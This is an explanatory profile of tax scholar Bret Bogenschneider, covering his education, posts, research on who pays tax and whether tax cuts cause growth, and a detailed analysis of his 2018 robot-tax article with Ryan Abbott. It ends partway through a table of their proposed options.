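# Bret Bogenschneider: tax law scholar and writer on taxing automation

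## Education, academic posts and the tax terms his work uses

Bret N. Bogenschneider is an American-trained tax scholar who writes about who pays tax, how tax lawyers reason, and how governments should tax work once machines do it. He is best known for *Should Robots Pay Taxes?*, an article he wrote with Ryan Abbott, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey in England who also holds a post at UCLA's medical school. Abbott and Bogenschneider (2017) argued that tax systems favour machines over workers and that governments lose revenue when machines replace workers. They posted the article online in March 2017, and the *Harvard Law & Policy Review* published it in 2018.

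A robot tax, or automation tax, is any rule that raises the tax on automated work or replaces the revenue lost when machines replace workers. When the paper came out, Bill Gates had just argued for such a tax, and the European Parliament had considered and rejected a tax on robot owners to pay for retraining, as the two authors noted in *How Tax Policy Favors Robots over Workers*, a post for Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

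Legal scholars took the question up quickly. Cynthia Estlund cited the article in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2018. In *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, Bogenschneider (2020) pointed to a book by Xavier Oberson and to law review articles by Orly Mazur and by Jay Soled and Kathleen Thomas. He also conceded that many researchers had answered no to the title question. By June 2026, readers had downloaded the original paper 4,610 times from SSRN, an online repository where scholars in law and the social sciences post their work.

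### Degrees and practice

Bogenschneider has a Juris Doctor (JD, the standard American law degree), an LLM in taxation (a master's degree for lawyers who specialise) and a PhD in international business taxation, according to the publisher's author note for his book *How America was Tricked on Tax Policy* (dated 2020 in the British Library catalogue). Only the doctorate's place and date are public. Neither the publisher's note nor the author notes on his articles give the schools or years for the JD and the LLM.

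The same biographies list no work for a law firm, accounting firm, company or tax authority. Many American tax academics practise first, so he may well have done so, but no public source documents it. This matters a little because some of his claims are about what practitioners do. In the 2020 robot article he wrote that tax avoidance planning is "nearly always one step ahead of the tax law". In *Tax Ethics and Legal Indeterminacy* (2020) he argued that tax lawyers, by arranging the facts of a transaction, sometimes push a case towards legal uncertainty, whereas nearly all other lawyers push away from it. Without a known practice record, these claims are best read as a scholar's account of the profession, and their strength depends on the evidence he cites.

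Bogenschneider completed the doctoral programme at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU) in October 2016, according to his contributor profile at The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. His dissertation was *A Postmodern Approach to International Business Taxation*. In the author note to a 2015 article, *Tax Jurisprudence with Benevolence and Love*, he gave WU as his affiliation and thanked the Austrian Science Fund.

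Bogenschneider almost certainly attended the programme that WU describes in *Doctoral Program in International Business Taxation (DIBT) receives doc.funds*, since its name matches his degree and the Austrian Science Fund helped to launch it in 2011. The programme is full-time, in English, and takes three years, so he started in about 2013 if he kept to the schedule. Students write the thesis in their own discipline, which may be law, business, public finance or economic psychology, and attend seminars in the others. His later work shows some of this mixture. In 2020, when he asked what an advanced AI might learn about the social norms of paying tax, he drew on Erich Kirchler, a psychologist who studies why people pay their taxes and is one of the programme's guest professors.

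He published his dissertation as 18 full-length law review articles in Europe and the United States rather than as a book, on subjects from Wittgenstein and Hegel to Google's corporate structure in Delaware. The count comes from his profile at The Conversation, where contributors usually supply their own text, but it is believable given how much he published in those years. In the footnotes of a 2017 article, he cited six of his own pieces from 2015 and 2016, one of them co-authored, in journals including the *British Tax Review* and the *Creighton Law Review*.

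### Academic posts

By June 2017 Bogenschneider was at the University of Surrey School of Law, according to his blog post with Abbott. Two months later, in *A Philosophy Toolkit for Tax Lawyers* (2017), he described himself as "Senior Lecturer (Associate Prof.)" there, adding the equivalent rank for American readers. His full title was Senior Lecturer in Finance Law and Ethics. Abbott worked in the same school, which is presumably how Bogenschneider, a tax scholar interested in philosophy, came to write about robots. No public source gives the month he arrived at Surrey or left.

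He had left Surrey by October 2020, when the robot article listed him as Assistant Professor of Accounting and Taxation at Indiana University East, a regional campus in Richmond, Indiana. In it he thanked Abbott for comments on the draft. Assistant professor is a junior title by American standards, one step below associate professor, the rank he had equated with his Surrey post. The larger change was his move from a law school to an accounting post, the kind of job in which a tax scholar mostly teaches business students. He continued to publish in law journals, where both of the 2020 articles appeared.

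His present position is less certain. As of June 2026, SSRN listed him at Texas A&M University–Kingsville, with an office in a building abbreviated "CBA". This probably stands for College of Business Administration, which would mean he has stayed in business education. The Kingsville address also appears on his 2017 paper with Abbott, so SSRN evidently attaches an author's newer affiliation to older work. He probably moved to Texas after 2020, but authors do not always update these listings when they change jobs, and no university directory entry, CV or recent author note is available to confirm the post or supply a title and start date.

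### Tax terms

Bogenschneider's arguments about automation depend on a few technical terms. Most of the examples below use an invented bottling company that can either hire a packer or buy a packing machine. The company's figures are also invented, but the American tax rates are real.

*Labour income* is what people earn by working, and *capital income* is what they earn by owning things such as machines, shares or a business. The packer's wage is labour income, and the dividend that the company pays to a shareholder is capital income. If the company replaces the packer with a machine, some of the money that used to be a wage becomes capital income, and who receives it depends on who owns the company. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation, the staff body that advises Congress on tax, wealthier groups in the United States hold a larger proportion of their wealth in shares, mutual funds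 and private businesses, while homes and vehicles matter most to people with little. The two kinds of income can be hard to tell apart when someone earns both, such as a shopkeeper who owns the shop and also works behind the counter.

*Wage taxes* are taxes on pay that fund social insurance, such as Social Security and Medicare in the United States. An American company that pays a packer $50,000 a year owes another $3,825 on top, or 7.65 per cent, and withholds the same amount from the packer's pay. It owes nothing of the kind on a machine. (In the blog post the two authors also named Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but general revenue pays for that.)

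A *deduction* is an amount that a taxpayer subtracts from income before applying the tax rate, so it saves more tax when the rate is higher. At the American federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, a $10,000 deduction saves the bottling company $2,100. At 35 per cent, the rate until the end of 2017, it would have saved $3,500. A high tax rate therefore makes profit less attractive and deductions more attractive, and Bogenschneider relies on the second effect in his 2020 article.

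The company can deduct wages in the year it pays them, but it ordinarily deducts a machine's cost over the years in which the machine wears out. *Accelerated depreciation* lets a firm deduct the cost faster than the machine loses value. Suppose the packing machine costs $100,000 and loses value evenly over ten years. Under ordinary depreciation, the company deducts $10,000 a year, which saves it $2,100 a year in tax at a 21 per cent rate. Under the most generous form of acceleration, it deducts the whole $100,000 in the first year and saves $21,000 at once.

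The total saving is $21,000 either way, but with acceleration the company can invest or spend the money sooner. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, and counting each saving at the end of its year, ten yearly savings of $2,100 are worth about $16,200 today, while a single first-year saving of $21,000 is worth $20,000. Acceleration in effect cuts the price of the machine by about $3,800, if the company has enough taxable profit to use the whole deduction. Abbott and Bogenschneider call this a "present value benefit" to firms that automate.

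Two rates measure how heavily someone is taxed. The *marginal tax rate* is the rate on the next unit of income, and the *average effective tax rate* is total tax divided by total income. If a country charges 10 per cent on the first $50,000 and 30 per cent on anything above it, someone who earns $80,000 pays $5,000 plus $9,000, or $14,000 in all. Their marginal rate is 30 per cent and their average rate is 17.5 per cent. The Concord Coalition, an American group that campaigns on the federal budget, points out in its history of top tax rates that the top rates politicians argue about are marginal rates and apply only to income above a threshold.

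Marginal rates matter for decisions, such as whether to work another shift or open another plant, while average rates show how the tax burden is shared. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group in Washington, estimated that in 2024 the middle fifth of Americans paid 26.4 per cent of their income in federal, state and local taxes together, and the top 1 per cent paid 34.8 per cent. Two scholars can report quite different average rates for the same people without either miscalculating, because they may differ on what counts as a tax and what counts as income. The marginal rate a taxpayer faces on an extra dollar may differ from the rate in the statute, because the law taxes some kinds of income more lightly than others.

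*Transfer pricing* is how companies in the same group set the prices they charge each other. For example, the bottling company might earn $10 million in a country with a 25 per cent tax rate, while a sister company in a country with a 5 per cent rate owns the software that runs its machines. If the sister company charges nothing for the software, the group pays $2.5 million in tax. If it charges $8 million a year, the group pays $500,000 in the first country and $400,000 in the second, a total of $900,000, without any change to the bottling. Tax authorities generally require the price to be one that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but unusual software may have no comparable price. Bogenschneider calls the threat of an audit a "semi-permeable barrier" to this kind of planning, and he treats the amount of tax multinationals pay as partly their own decision.

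*Tax neutrality* is the principle that tax should not change a choice, here the choice between a worker and a machine. Suppose the packer costs the bottling company $50,000 a year before tax, and a machine that does the same work costs $52,000 a year in total. Without the tax, the company should hire the packer. The employer's wage tax of $3,825 raises the cost of the packer to $53,825, so the company buys the machine, even though the machine uses more resources to pack the same bottles. (This assumes that the wage does not fall to absorb the tax. If it fell far enough, the company would still hire.) The government could restore neutrality by taxing the machine more or the packer less, but the effects on revenue would be very different. If Congress abolished the wage tax, for example, Social Security would lose its main source of money.

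## His research on who pays tax and whether tax cuts cause growth

Between 2014 and 2018, Bogenschneider published several articles about ordinary taxpayers and companies, and his work on robots relies on them. In most of them he argues that American workers pay too large a share of the country's taxes and that the economic case for taxing capital lightly is weaker than it looks.

### What workers pay

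This research starts from *The Effective Tax Rate of U.S. Persons by Income Level*, a 2014 article in the trade journal *Tax Notes*, in which Bogenschneider calculated all the taxes people pay, to every level of government, as a percentage of their income. He summarised the results in *Critical Legal Studies and Regressive Taxation in the United States* (2015). The poorest fifth of Americans paid 27 per cent, the next three fifths paid 25, 24 and 23 per cent, and the richest fifth paid 9 per cent. On these figures the system is regressive, meaning the average rate falls as income rises.

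When Abbott and Bogenschneider cited the 2014 study in their robot article, they wrote that workers pay between 25 and 55 per cent in tax. The lower figure fits Bogenschneider's summary. The upper figure is about twice the highest rate the summary gives for any income group, and they did not explain where it came from, though some individual workers may well pay that much.

Official tables give a different picture partly because they count fewer taxes. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Distributional Effects of the "Tax Reform Act of 2014"* (2014) counted only federal taxes. Bogenschneider added state and local taxes, such as sales and property taxes, which take a larger share of small incomes. He also stressed wage taxes, which start with the first dollar of earnings. In 2014 the employer's and worker's Social Security taxes together were 12.4 per cent of the first $117,000 of wages, according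 to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Tax System*. The tax therefore came to at most $14,508, which was 1.24 per cent of pay for someone who earned $1.17 million.

He argued that tax credits for low earners usually don't offset these wage taxes, and federal figures support him. The Economic Policy Institute's *Effective tax rates for selected federal taxes, by income group, 1979–2007* shows that in 2007 the poorest fifth received 6.8 per cent of their income back through the income tax but paid 8.8 per cent in payroll tax. Corporate and excise taxes brought their total federal rate to 4 per cent.

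His figure of 27 per cent is 23 points higher than the 4 per cent figure. State and local taxes might account for 12 or so of those points, which leaves about ten to explain. A broad definition of tax may explain some of them. In *Wage Taxation and Public Health* (2016), he proposed that "wage taxes" should cover every tax, fee or compulsory payment that workers make out of their earnings. He also quoted his 2014 study on the Supreme Court's treatment of the health insurance mandate as a tax, which suggests that he counted some insurance costs. Unclaimed credits may explain another part of the gap. He objected that the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, assumes that poor people claim every benefit they are due, when many never file a return.

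The larger disagreement is about the rich. Citizens for Tax Justice (2014), a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the wealthy, also counted all federal, state and local taxes. It split the top fifth into four smaller groups, so its last entry below is a range.

| Income group | Bogenschneider | Citizens for Tax Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 25% | 22.9% |
| Middle fifth | 24% | 26.9% |
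| Fourth fifth | 23% | 30.0% |
| Top fifth | 9% | 31.5% to 33.3% |

The two estimates are close for people on modest incomes but very far apart for the top fifth. An obvious possible explanation is that they define income differently. Bogenschneider complained that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which publishes the best-known official tables, adds corporate tax to what shareholders pay without adding the matching profit to their income. He was partly right. As Equitable Growth's *The funny math of top U.S. tax rates* explains, such tables do add income, but only an amount equal to the tax, so they leave out the profit that the company keeps.

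The effect can be large. Suppose a shareholder has $100 of cash income and pays $20 in tax on it. Their share of a company's profit is another $100. The company pays $35 of that in tax and keeps the rest. If the shareholder bears all of the corporate tax, the official method gives $55 of tax on $135 of income, or 41 per cent. Counting the whole profit as income gives $55 on $200, or 27.5 per cent.

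However, Citizens for Tax Justice counted undistributed profits as income, and its tax rates still rose with income all the way up the scale. That leaves unrealised gains, the increase in the value of shares and other assets that the owner has not sold. Bogenschneider argued in another 2015 article that official statistics understate inequality by ignoring them. The 9 per cent figure must count some income of this kind. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Kiplinger Tax Letter Reveals the Top 0.001% of Earners Pay* (2026), taxpayers as a whole recently paid 14.1 per cent of their reported income in federal income tax alone, and the bottom half paid 3.7 per cent. The top fifth therefore pay more than 14.1 per cent before any other tax. For all their taxes to come to 9 per cent, their true income would have to be more than 50 per cent higher than their tax returns show.

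There is a reasonable argument for counting unrealised gains, since someone whose shares rise by $1 million is richer whether or not they sell. But one year's rate can be misleading, because these gains swing with the stock market and some of the tax on them is paid later. On ordinary definitions of income, the American system is mildly progressive. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (2020), whose model produced the Citizens for Tax Justice figures, concluded that the total rate rises with income, though less than many people believe. The exception is at the very top, where the highest-earning 0.001 per cent paid 23.61 per cent in federal income tax, compared with 26.3 per cent for the top 1 per cent as a whole.

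For the argument about robots, the workers' rate matters more than the top one, and a figure of around 25 per cent is reasonable.

### What large companies pay

Employees can do little to reduce their taxable income, while multinationals have many options. Bogenschneider wrote that for tax planning "it is much better to be dead, multinational and incorporated". He tried to measure the multinationals' advantage in *The Effective Tax Rates of U.S. Firms with Permanent Deferral*, another 2014 *Tax Notes* article.

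At that time the United States generally taxed a foreign subsidiary's profits only when the parent company brought them home. A company could declare the profits permanently reinvested abroad and leave the future American tax out of its accounts. At the old American rate of 35 per cent, a group that earned $60 million at home and $40 million in a country with no corporate tax would owe $21 million on the domestic profit. If it never brought the rest home, its average rate would be 21 per cent.

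Bogenschneider also assumed that Congress would offer a tax holiday every ten years, like the one in 2004 that let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of about 5 per cent. In the example, that would raise the group's average rate to about 23 per cent.

Companies report different profits to shareholders and to tax authorities, and Bogenschneider could not tell how much of the unexplained gap came from permanently reinvested earnings, so he calculated the effective tax rate under a range of assumptions. His average for large firms, near 20 per cent, depends on which assumption is right, but it is believable. The Economic Policy Institute reported that several studies using different methods put the effective federal rate between 13 and 19 per cent.

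He used these findings to dispute the claim that high taxes were driving American companies abroad. He argued that the claim relied on the statutory rate, whereas companies respond to the rate they pay. The Congressional Research Service's *International Corporate Tax Rate Comparisons and Policy Implications* supports him on average rates. It found that the American statutory rate was higher than other countries' rates, but the average effective rate was about the same. *Does Parenting Matter?*, a comparison of multinationals with large American operations, has more mixed results. American firms paid a tax rate 5 percentage points higher than foreign ones in profitable years but did better in loss years, which were about 30 per cent of the sample.

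Congress cut the rate to 21 per cent in 2017 and largely ended this form of deferral, so his estimate describes the old system.

### Why a high rate might attract investment

In *The Tax Paradox of Capital Investment* (2015), Bogenschneider argued that a high corporate tax rate can attract investment by making deductions more valuable. Politicians who want to cut the tax usually argue that a lower rate encourages investment.

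Whether this works depends on when the firm deducts its costs and where it pays tax on the income. Suppose a firm invests $100 in a machine, receives $110 a year later, and has enough other profit to use any deduction. The table shows the return on the money it puts in after tax.

| Tax treatment | Return at a 35% rate | Return at a 21% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts the $100 a year later, pays tax on the $110 | 6.5% | 7.9% |
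| Deducts the $100 at once, pays tax on the $110 | 10% | 10% |
| Deducts the $100 at once, moves the $10 profit to a zero-tax country | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Deducts the $100 at once, moves the whole $110 to a zero-tax country | 69% | 39% |

The second row is the important one. At a 35 per cent rate, the immediate deduction saves $35, so the machine costs the firm $65. A year later the firm keeps $71.50 of the $110, which is 10 per cent more than $65. At 21 per cent it spends $79 and keeps $86.90, again 10 per cent more. The government is in effect a silent partner that puts up part of the cost and takes the same part of the receipts. This is why Fichtner and Michel, in *How Does the Corporate Tax Code Distort Capital Investments?*, wrote that immediate deduction produces a zero effective rate on investment that a firm pays for with its own shareholders' money. (They favoured it for that reason.)

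With an immediate deduction alone, then, a high tax rate does not change the return. It raises the return if the firm deducts the cost in a high-tax country and receives the income in a low-tax one. The 69 per cent in the last row is an extreme case, because the firm has to move all of its receipts out of the high-tax country, including the part that repays the $100. If the firm moves only the profit, which is more realistic, the advantage of the higher rate falls to less than 3 points.

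The paradox can also arise without profit shifting. Suppose the firm's alternative to the machine is a bond that pays 10 per cent taxable interest. The bond yields 6.5 per cent after tax at the 35 per cent rate and 7.9 per cent at 21 per cent, while the machine yields 10 per cent at both. Raising the rate therefore makes the machine more attractive relative to the bond. Economists knew about such effects long before 2015, and Sinn (1987) discussed a "taxation paradox" together with depreciation allowances.

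American law has since moved towards the second row. For five years from 2017, Congress let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, and in 2025 it made the rule permanent. This makes Bogenschneider's argument more relevant now than when he made it, at least for equipment.

There is much less evidence that firms behave this way. Several studies of company accounts have found that higher effective tax rates go with less investment. Edgerton's *Investment, Accounting, and the Salience of the Corporate Income Tax* (2011) gives a reason why deductions may matter less than the arithmetic implies. Early deductions change when a company pays tax, but under accounting rules that timing doesn't affect reported profit. Managers who care about reported profit may therefore give early deductions little weight.

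Gordon, Kalambokidis and Slemrod (2003), in *A New Summary Measure of the Effective Tax Rate on Investment*, noted that standard measures put a high tax rate on new investment, yet the government apparently collected very little from capital income. Heavy deductions and profit shifting would produce that pattern, but so would other things, and it does not show that a higher rate leads to more investment. Bogenschneider's point is a useful warning that a rate cut also makes deductions less valuable, but it is unproven as a prediction of what firms will do.

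### Whether tax cuts cause growth

In *Causation, Science & Taxation* (2018), Bogenschneider complained that tax scholars rarely discuss cause and effect. He argued that they decide which policy is fair and then defend it, when they should test whether it does what its supporters promise. He picked out three theories he considered weak.

The Laffer curve is the idea that above some point a higher tax rate brings in less revenue. Bogenschneider attacked the strong version, in which rate cuts pay for themselves. Taxable profits would have to rise by two-thirds for a cut from 35 to 21 per cent to pay for itself. Some economists have come close to the strong version. The Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Tax Reform* (2017) recorded Kevin Hassett's suggestion at a Treasury conference that a lower corporate rate would increase revenue.

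He also rejected the "small open economy" model of corporate tax. In this model, a country is too small to affect the worldwide return on capital, so investors leave until they earn the same after tax as they would elsewhere. Workers cannot leave so easily, so they bear the tax through lower wages. The United States is not a small economy, and according to National Affairs' *Progressivity, Redistribution, and Inequality*, the CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation assume that capital bears three-quarters of the corporate tax. On this point he was arguing against an extreme view that these official forecasters had not adopted.

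He also criticized "trickle-down" economics, particularly the concept of deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax discourages people from working or investing. He objected that supporters apply the concept to income taxes but forget wage taxes. This is a fair criticism of some politicians but less fair to economists, who do study how wage taxes affect work. In the 2016 article he made the unusual suggestion that a higher tax on very low wages may make people work more, because they still have to pay the rent.

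Whether tax cuts cause growth is hard to test because governments do not change tax rates at random. If Congress cuts taxes in a recession and the economy then recovers, lower taxes will correlate with growth whether the cut helped or the recovery was coming anyway.

The American evidence is also disputed. Citizens for Tax Justice quoted a Congressional Research Service report that found "little relationship" between growth and either top marginal rates or average marginal rates on labour income. *Marginal Tax Rates and U.S. Growth*, a reply to a 2012 study by the same service, used that study's data but looked at growth over the three to five years after a tax change instead of in the year of the change. Over that longer period, tax cuts did seem to bring faster growth. A longer period is sensible because firms need time to react, but it also allows more time for other events to affect growth.

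The argument over corporate tax has gone much the same way. Thomas Hungerford of the Economic Policy Institute found no evidence that high corporate rates reduce growth. William McBride of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower rates, objected in *Contra Every Major Study, EPI Claims Corporate Tax Does Not Affect Growth*. McBride overstated the agreement among studies in that title. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities checked 26 studies that the Tax Foundation had cited and concluded, in *What Really Is the Evidence on Taxes and Growth?*, that 12 did not support the claim that tax increases harm growth. The center leans the other way politically, but anyone can check its count. Bogenschneider was right that nobody has established a general rule that tax cuts cause growth, though nobody has shown that they never do. The effect may well depend on which tax Congress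 cuts and how it pays for the cut.

As a solution, he proposed relying more on tax lawyers and accountants, whose experience he called a clinical form of scientific knowledge. An adviser who sets up a subsidiary in Ireland knows why the client wanted it, which a statistician with national data may not, so this experience is good evidence about tax avoidance. It is poor evidence about growth, because advisers see only their own clients and cannot observe what the economy would have done under a different tax rate.

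Bogenschneider was also less strict with his own causal claims than with those of people who supported tax cuts. In the 2016 article he argued that wage taxes damage health by pushing some workers into poverty, lengthening their hours, increasing inequality and leaving parents with less to spend on their children. Each step is plausible, and he cited research showing that health improves when working hours fall in a recession. But he did not measure the effect of wage taxes themselves, and wrote instead that we should assume by default that they do some harm.

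### The philosophical articles and the book

Much of his other early work applies philosophy to tax law. In his 2017 guide to philosophy for tax lawyers, Bogenschneider wrote that tax scholars use moral philosophy for every problem, including those it doesn't suit. He wanted them to use theories of science, language and mind as well.

In *Wittgenstein on Why Tax Law is Comprehensible* (2015), Bogenschneider applied the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to tax terms. Wittgenstein argued that people learn what a word means from how others use it, not by matching it to an object. For instance, a tax lawyer knows from practice when a payment that a contract calls "interest" is really a dividend, even though no definition covers every case.

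He then used the idea to defend general anti-avoidance rules, which let a tax authority disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to save tax. Critics say these rules are too vague for taxpayers to know what is allowed. Bogenschneider compared them to Wittgenstein's signposts, which can be misread but which people who know the custom can follow. The comparison works well for obvious cases. It helps less with the new and complicated schemes that end up in court, because experienced lawyers disagree about what the custom is.

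His own work on indeterminacy shows the same difficulty. In *Factual Indeterminacy in International Tax Law* (2016), he argued that the facts of a tax case can be uncertain because they depend on other uncertain areas of law. For example, whether a company owns a patent may depend on a disputed contract. The two positions are compatible, since a lawyer can understand a tax rule and still not know how it applies.

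*The Missing Hegelian Revival in Tax Jurisprudence* is more eccentric. In it, Bogenschneider treated paying tax as part of a citizen's ethical life, something a person might freely want to do, and suggested that the state celebrate people who pay a lot.

His 2020 book, *How America was Tricked on Tax Policy*, brings this philosophical interest to a general attack on American tax policy. The Australian bookseller Abbey's reproduces praise from two academics. One, Erik Jensen, an emeritus law professor at Case Western Reserve University, noted that the book draws on philosophy of science, moral philosophy and economics. He allowed that readers might disagree with all of its "condemnation of American tax policy" but thought that serious people should engage with it. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are not independent reviews, and Jensen did not say that Bogenschneider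 was right.

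## "Should Robots Pay Taxes?", the 2018 article with Ryan Abbott

Abbott, a doctor and lawyer, came to the subject from outside tax law. By 2017 he had written about inventions made by AI and about who should pay when a machine injures someone. In a later podcast interview, Tax Notes' *Should We Have a Robot Tax?*, he said "I'm not a tax person" and explained that robots interested him because the law treats people and machines differently even when they do the same thing. The interview seems to be the closest thing to a first-hand account of how he and Bogenschneider, his colleague at Surrey, came to work together.

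In mid-February 2017 the European Parliament rejected a proposed robot tax, and a day later Bill Gates endorsed one in an interview with the news site Quartz. His example, according to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says robots that take your job should pay taxes too*, was a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the idea "profoundly misguided" in early March. Abbott and Bogenschneider dated their working paper 13 March, less than four weeks after the vote. They may well have started it before Gates spoke, since law review articles usually take longer than four weeks to write.

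The footnotes suggest who contributed what. Abbott and Bogenschneider cited four of Bogenschneider's articles for the tax rate on workers, the 20 per cent average rate on large companies, the argument that high rates make deductions more valuable, and his doubts that tax cuts cause growth. They cited Abbott's earlier work on machines that invent things and on the safety benefits of automation. They also credited Martin Ford and William Meisel, who had already argued that payroll taxes encourage firms to automate.

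### Why a firm might prefer the robot

Abbott and Bogenschneider argued that a firm avoids the employer's wage taxes and gains from accelerated depreciation when it replaces a worker with a machine. Sales taxes also favor machines, because many states exempt business machinery and workers need higher pay to cover the tax on their own purchases.

In the article's main example, a robot costs $50,000 over some period and a worker costs $45,000. Without taxes, the firm would hire the worker. If tax benefits reduce the robot's cost to $40,000, the firm buys the robot and saves $5,000, even though the robot uses $5,000 more in real resources than the worker.

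The example illustrates the mechanism well, but Abbott and Bogenschneider did not say where the $10,000 benefit came from. It looks high for the United States. The employer's share of federal wage taxes on $45,000 is at most $3,443, so faster deductions and sales-tax exemptions would have to make up the rest.

They also claimed that faster deductions let a company report higher profits to shareholders, and that this may matter more to large firms than the cash. This seems mistaken. A company that postpones tax by deducting early generally has to record the postponed tax as a cost immediately, so its reported profit stays the same.

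### Testing the depreciation example

To illustrate depreciation, Abbott and Bogenschneider imagined a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts seven years, and a worker who earns $100,000 over the same period. The firm deducts $50,000 of the robot's cost in the first year, $30,000 in the second, $10,000 in the third and smaller amounts after that. Suppose the smaller amounts are $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the firm claims each deduction at the end of the year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the deductions for the robot are worth about $91,300 today, and those for the worker's wages about $82,700. At a 21 per cent tax rate, the robot saves the firm about $1,800 more in tax.

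But the firm pays for the robot at the start and pays the worker over seven years. The wages are worth only $82,700 today, so the robot costs $17,300 more before tax and $15,500 more after tax. Income tax alone gives this firm no reason to buy the robot.

The law professor Daniel Hemel, whom Abbott and Bogenschneider had thanked for comments on their article, made a fairer comparison in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2020). In his example, the robot's price equals the present value of the worker's wages, and the firm deducts that price immediately. The firm could instead put the same sum into another investment, also deduct it immediately, and draw on the investment to pay the worker. The two choices cost the same, so tax does not affect the decision.

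Hemel's result holds if the firm would otherwise make another deductible investment, such as a different machine, but not if it would keep the money in a bank account or a bond. Abbott and Bogenschneider had covered this case in a footnote, writing that faster deductions benefit a firm with spare cash earning a low return.

Suppose the robot costs $82,700 and the firm's cash earns 5 per cent interest, taxed at 21 per cent. With an immediate deduction, the robot costs about $65,300 after tax. To pay the worker for seven years, the firm must set aside about $67,900, because it loses part of the interest to tax. The income tax therefore favours the robot by about $2,600, or 3 per cent of its price. The employer's wage tax adds about $5,200 to the cost of the worker, so wage taxes account for about two-thirds of the robot's total tax advantage.

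This assumes that the employer bears the wage tax. Hemel pointed out that most economists think workers bear it through lower pay, in which case the tax gives firms no reason to automate. Abbott and Bogenschneider did not answer this objection. In one footnote they wrote that economists generally think capital bears the cost of wage taxes, the opposite of the view Hemel described. Their argument is strongest for workers on the minimum wage, whose pay cannot legally fall to absorb the tax. The McDonald's cashier, one of their examples, often earns the minimum wage.

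Hemel added that the price of a robot is largely the cost of other people's work. If a bar replaces its bartenders with robots, much of what it pays for the machines goes to the engineers who designed them, and the engineers' employer owes wage taxes too.

### How large the bias is

Hemel also questioned whether American law favours capital, because the answer depends on the standard of comparison. In his example, Lisa earns $10, pays 40 per cent tax, saves the remaining $6 for a year at 10 per cent interest and then spends it.

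| Tax on Lisa's interest | What she can spend |
|---|---|
| 40%, as under a pure income tax | $6.36 |
| 20%, closer to American law | $6.48 |
| None, equivalent to a tax on spending | $6.60 |

American law taxes Lisa too lightly if the ideal is an income tax and too heavily if the ideal is a tax on spending. Hemel wanted supporters of taxes on capital to defend them on better grounds than robots, but he was not arguing against the taxes themselves.

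The economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo tried to measure the bias in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They concluded that the American system favours capital and that firms automate too much as a result. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that in the 1980s and 1990s an employer had to spend $125 for a worker to take home $100. Michel, who disputes that capital is undertaxed, writes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the 2020 paper puts the effective rate at about 25 per cent for labour and 5 per cent for equipment and software. The summary by Brookings, the think tank that published the paper, gives a labour rate above 28.5 per cent.

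Acemoglu and colleagues modelled the taxes that would be best for society instead of assuming that the two rates should be equal. This answers part of Hemel's complaint about baselines. In their model, moving to those taxes would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and labour's share of national income by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 per cent. If only modest reforms are possible, they would add a tax on automation, because the last tasks that firms automate displace workers without raising productivity much.

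The Tax Foundation objected that they had left out the useful work people can do once a self-checkout machine takes over their old task. The dispute about who bears a tax also matters here because the labour rate includes income tax, which costs the employer only if workers get higher pay to compensate. Even so, the paper is much better evidence of a bias than the examples in the 2018 article.

Congress has since increased the tax advantage for machines. Acemoglu and colleagues suggested cutting back the first-year deduction, known as "bonus depreciation". Thomson Reuters' *IRS Provides Guidance on Post-OBBB Bonus Depreciation* explains that this deduction is now permanently 100 per cent. The IRS (2026) has confirmed that it covers eligible property acquired after 19 January 2025. The firm in the article's example could now deduct all $100,000 in the first year. At 5 per cent interest, this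 is worth only about $800 more in tax savings than the original schedule, because that schedule was already fast.

### The lost revenue

Abbott and Bogenschneider were even more concerned about government revenue. In 2015 individual income taxes made up 49.8 per cent of the Internal Revenue Service's net collections, employment taxes 35.2 per cent and business income taxes 11.7 per cent. They wrote that most of the tax base would disappear if machines replaced every worker tomorrow.

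To estimate the loss, they started from a claim by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities and eliminate $2.7 trillion in American wages. They multiplied those wages by their tax rate of 25 to 55 per cent, which gives about $0.7 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. They called the method "very rough". In one version of the abstract, in Indiana University's repository, Abbott and Bogenschneider warn of "potentially trillions" in losses, while the published abstract has "potentially hundreds of billions".

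The lower wording is wiser, because the calculation treats the wages as if they vanished. If a firm saves $100 in wages, the money becomes profit, lower prices or someone else's pay, and the government taxes some of it. If it all becomes profit taxed at 20 per cent, the average rate Bogenschneider had found for large companies, and the workers' rate was 25 per cent, the government loses $5 instead of $25. The total loss then falls from $675 billion to $135 billion. The estimate also leaves out any new jobs that displaced workers find, although Abbott and Bogenschneider acknowledged that technology had created more jobs than it destroyed in every earlier automation scare.

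European figures also suggest a smaller loss. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts the average tax rate in the European Union at 37.0 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income. If €100 moves from wages to capital income, governments lose about €17 of the €37 they collected on the wages. The loss would vary by country, because the difference between the two rates ranges from 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia.

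Hemel thought revenue might even rise if most of the gains from automation go to salaried employees, because the engineers who design robots pay higher marginal rates than the bartenders the robots displace. He conceded that company founders who hold their shares until they die can avoid much of the tax on their gains.

### The five options

Abbott and Bogenschneider proposed five changes and suggested that governments combine some of them.

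| Option | How it would work | Drawback they admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow deductions | Highly automated firms lose part of their depreciation deductions, and states end sales-tax exemptions for machines | Does not replace the wage taxes that fund social insurance |
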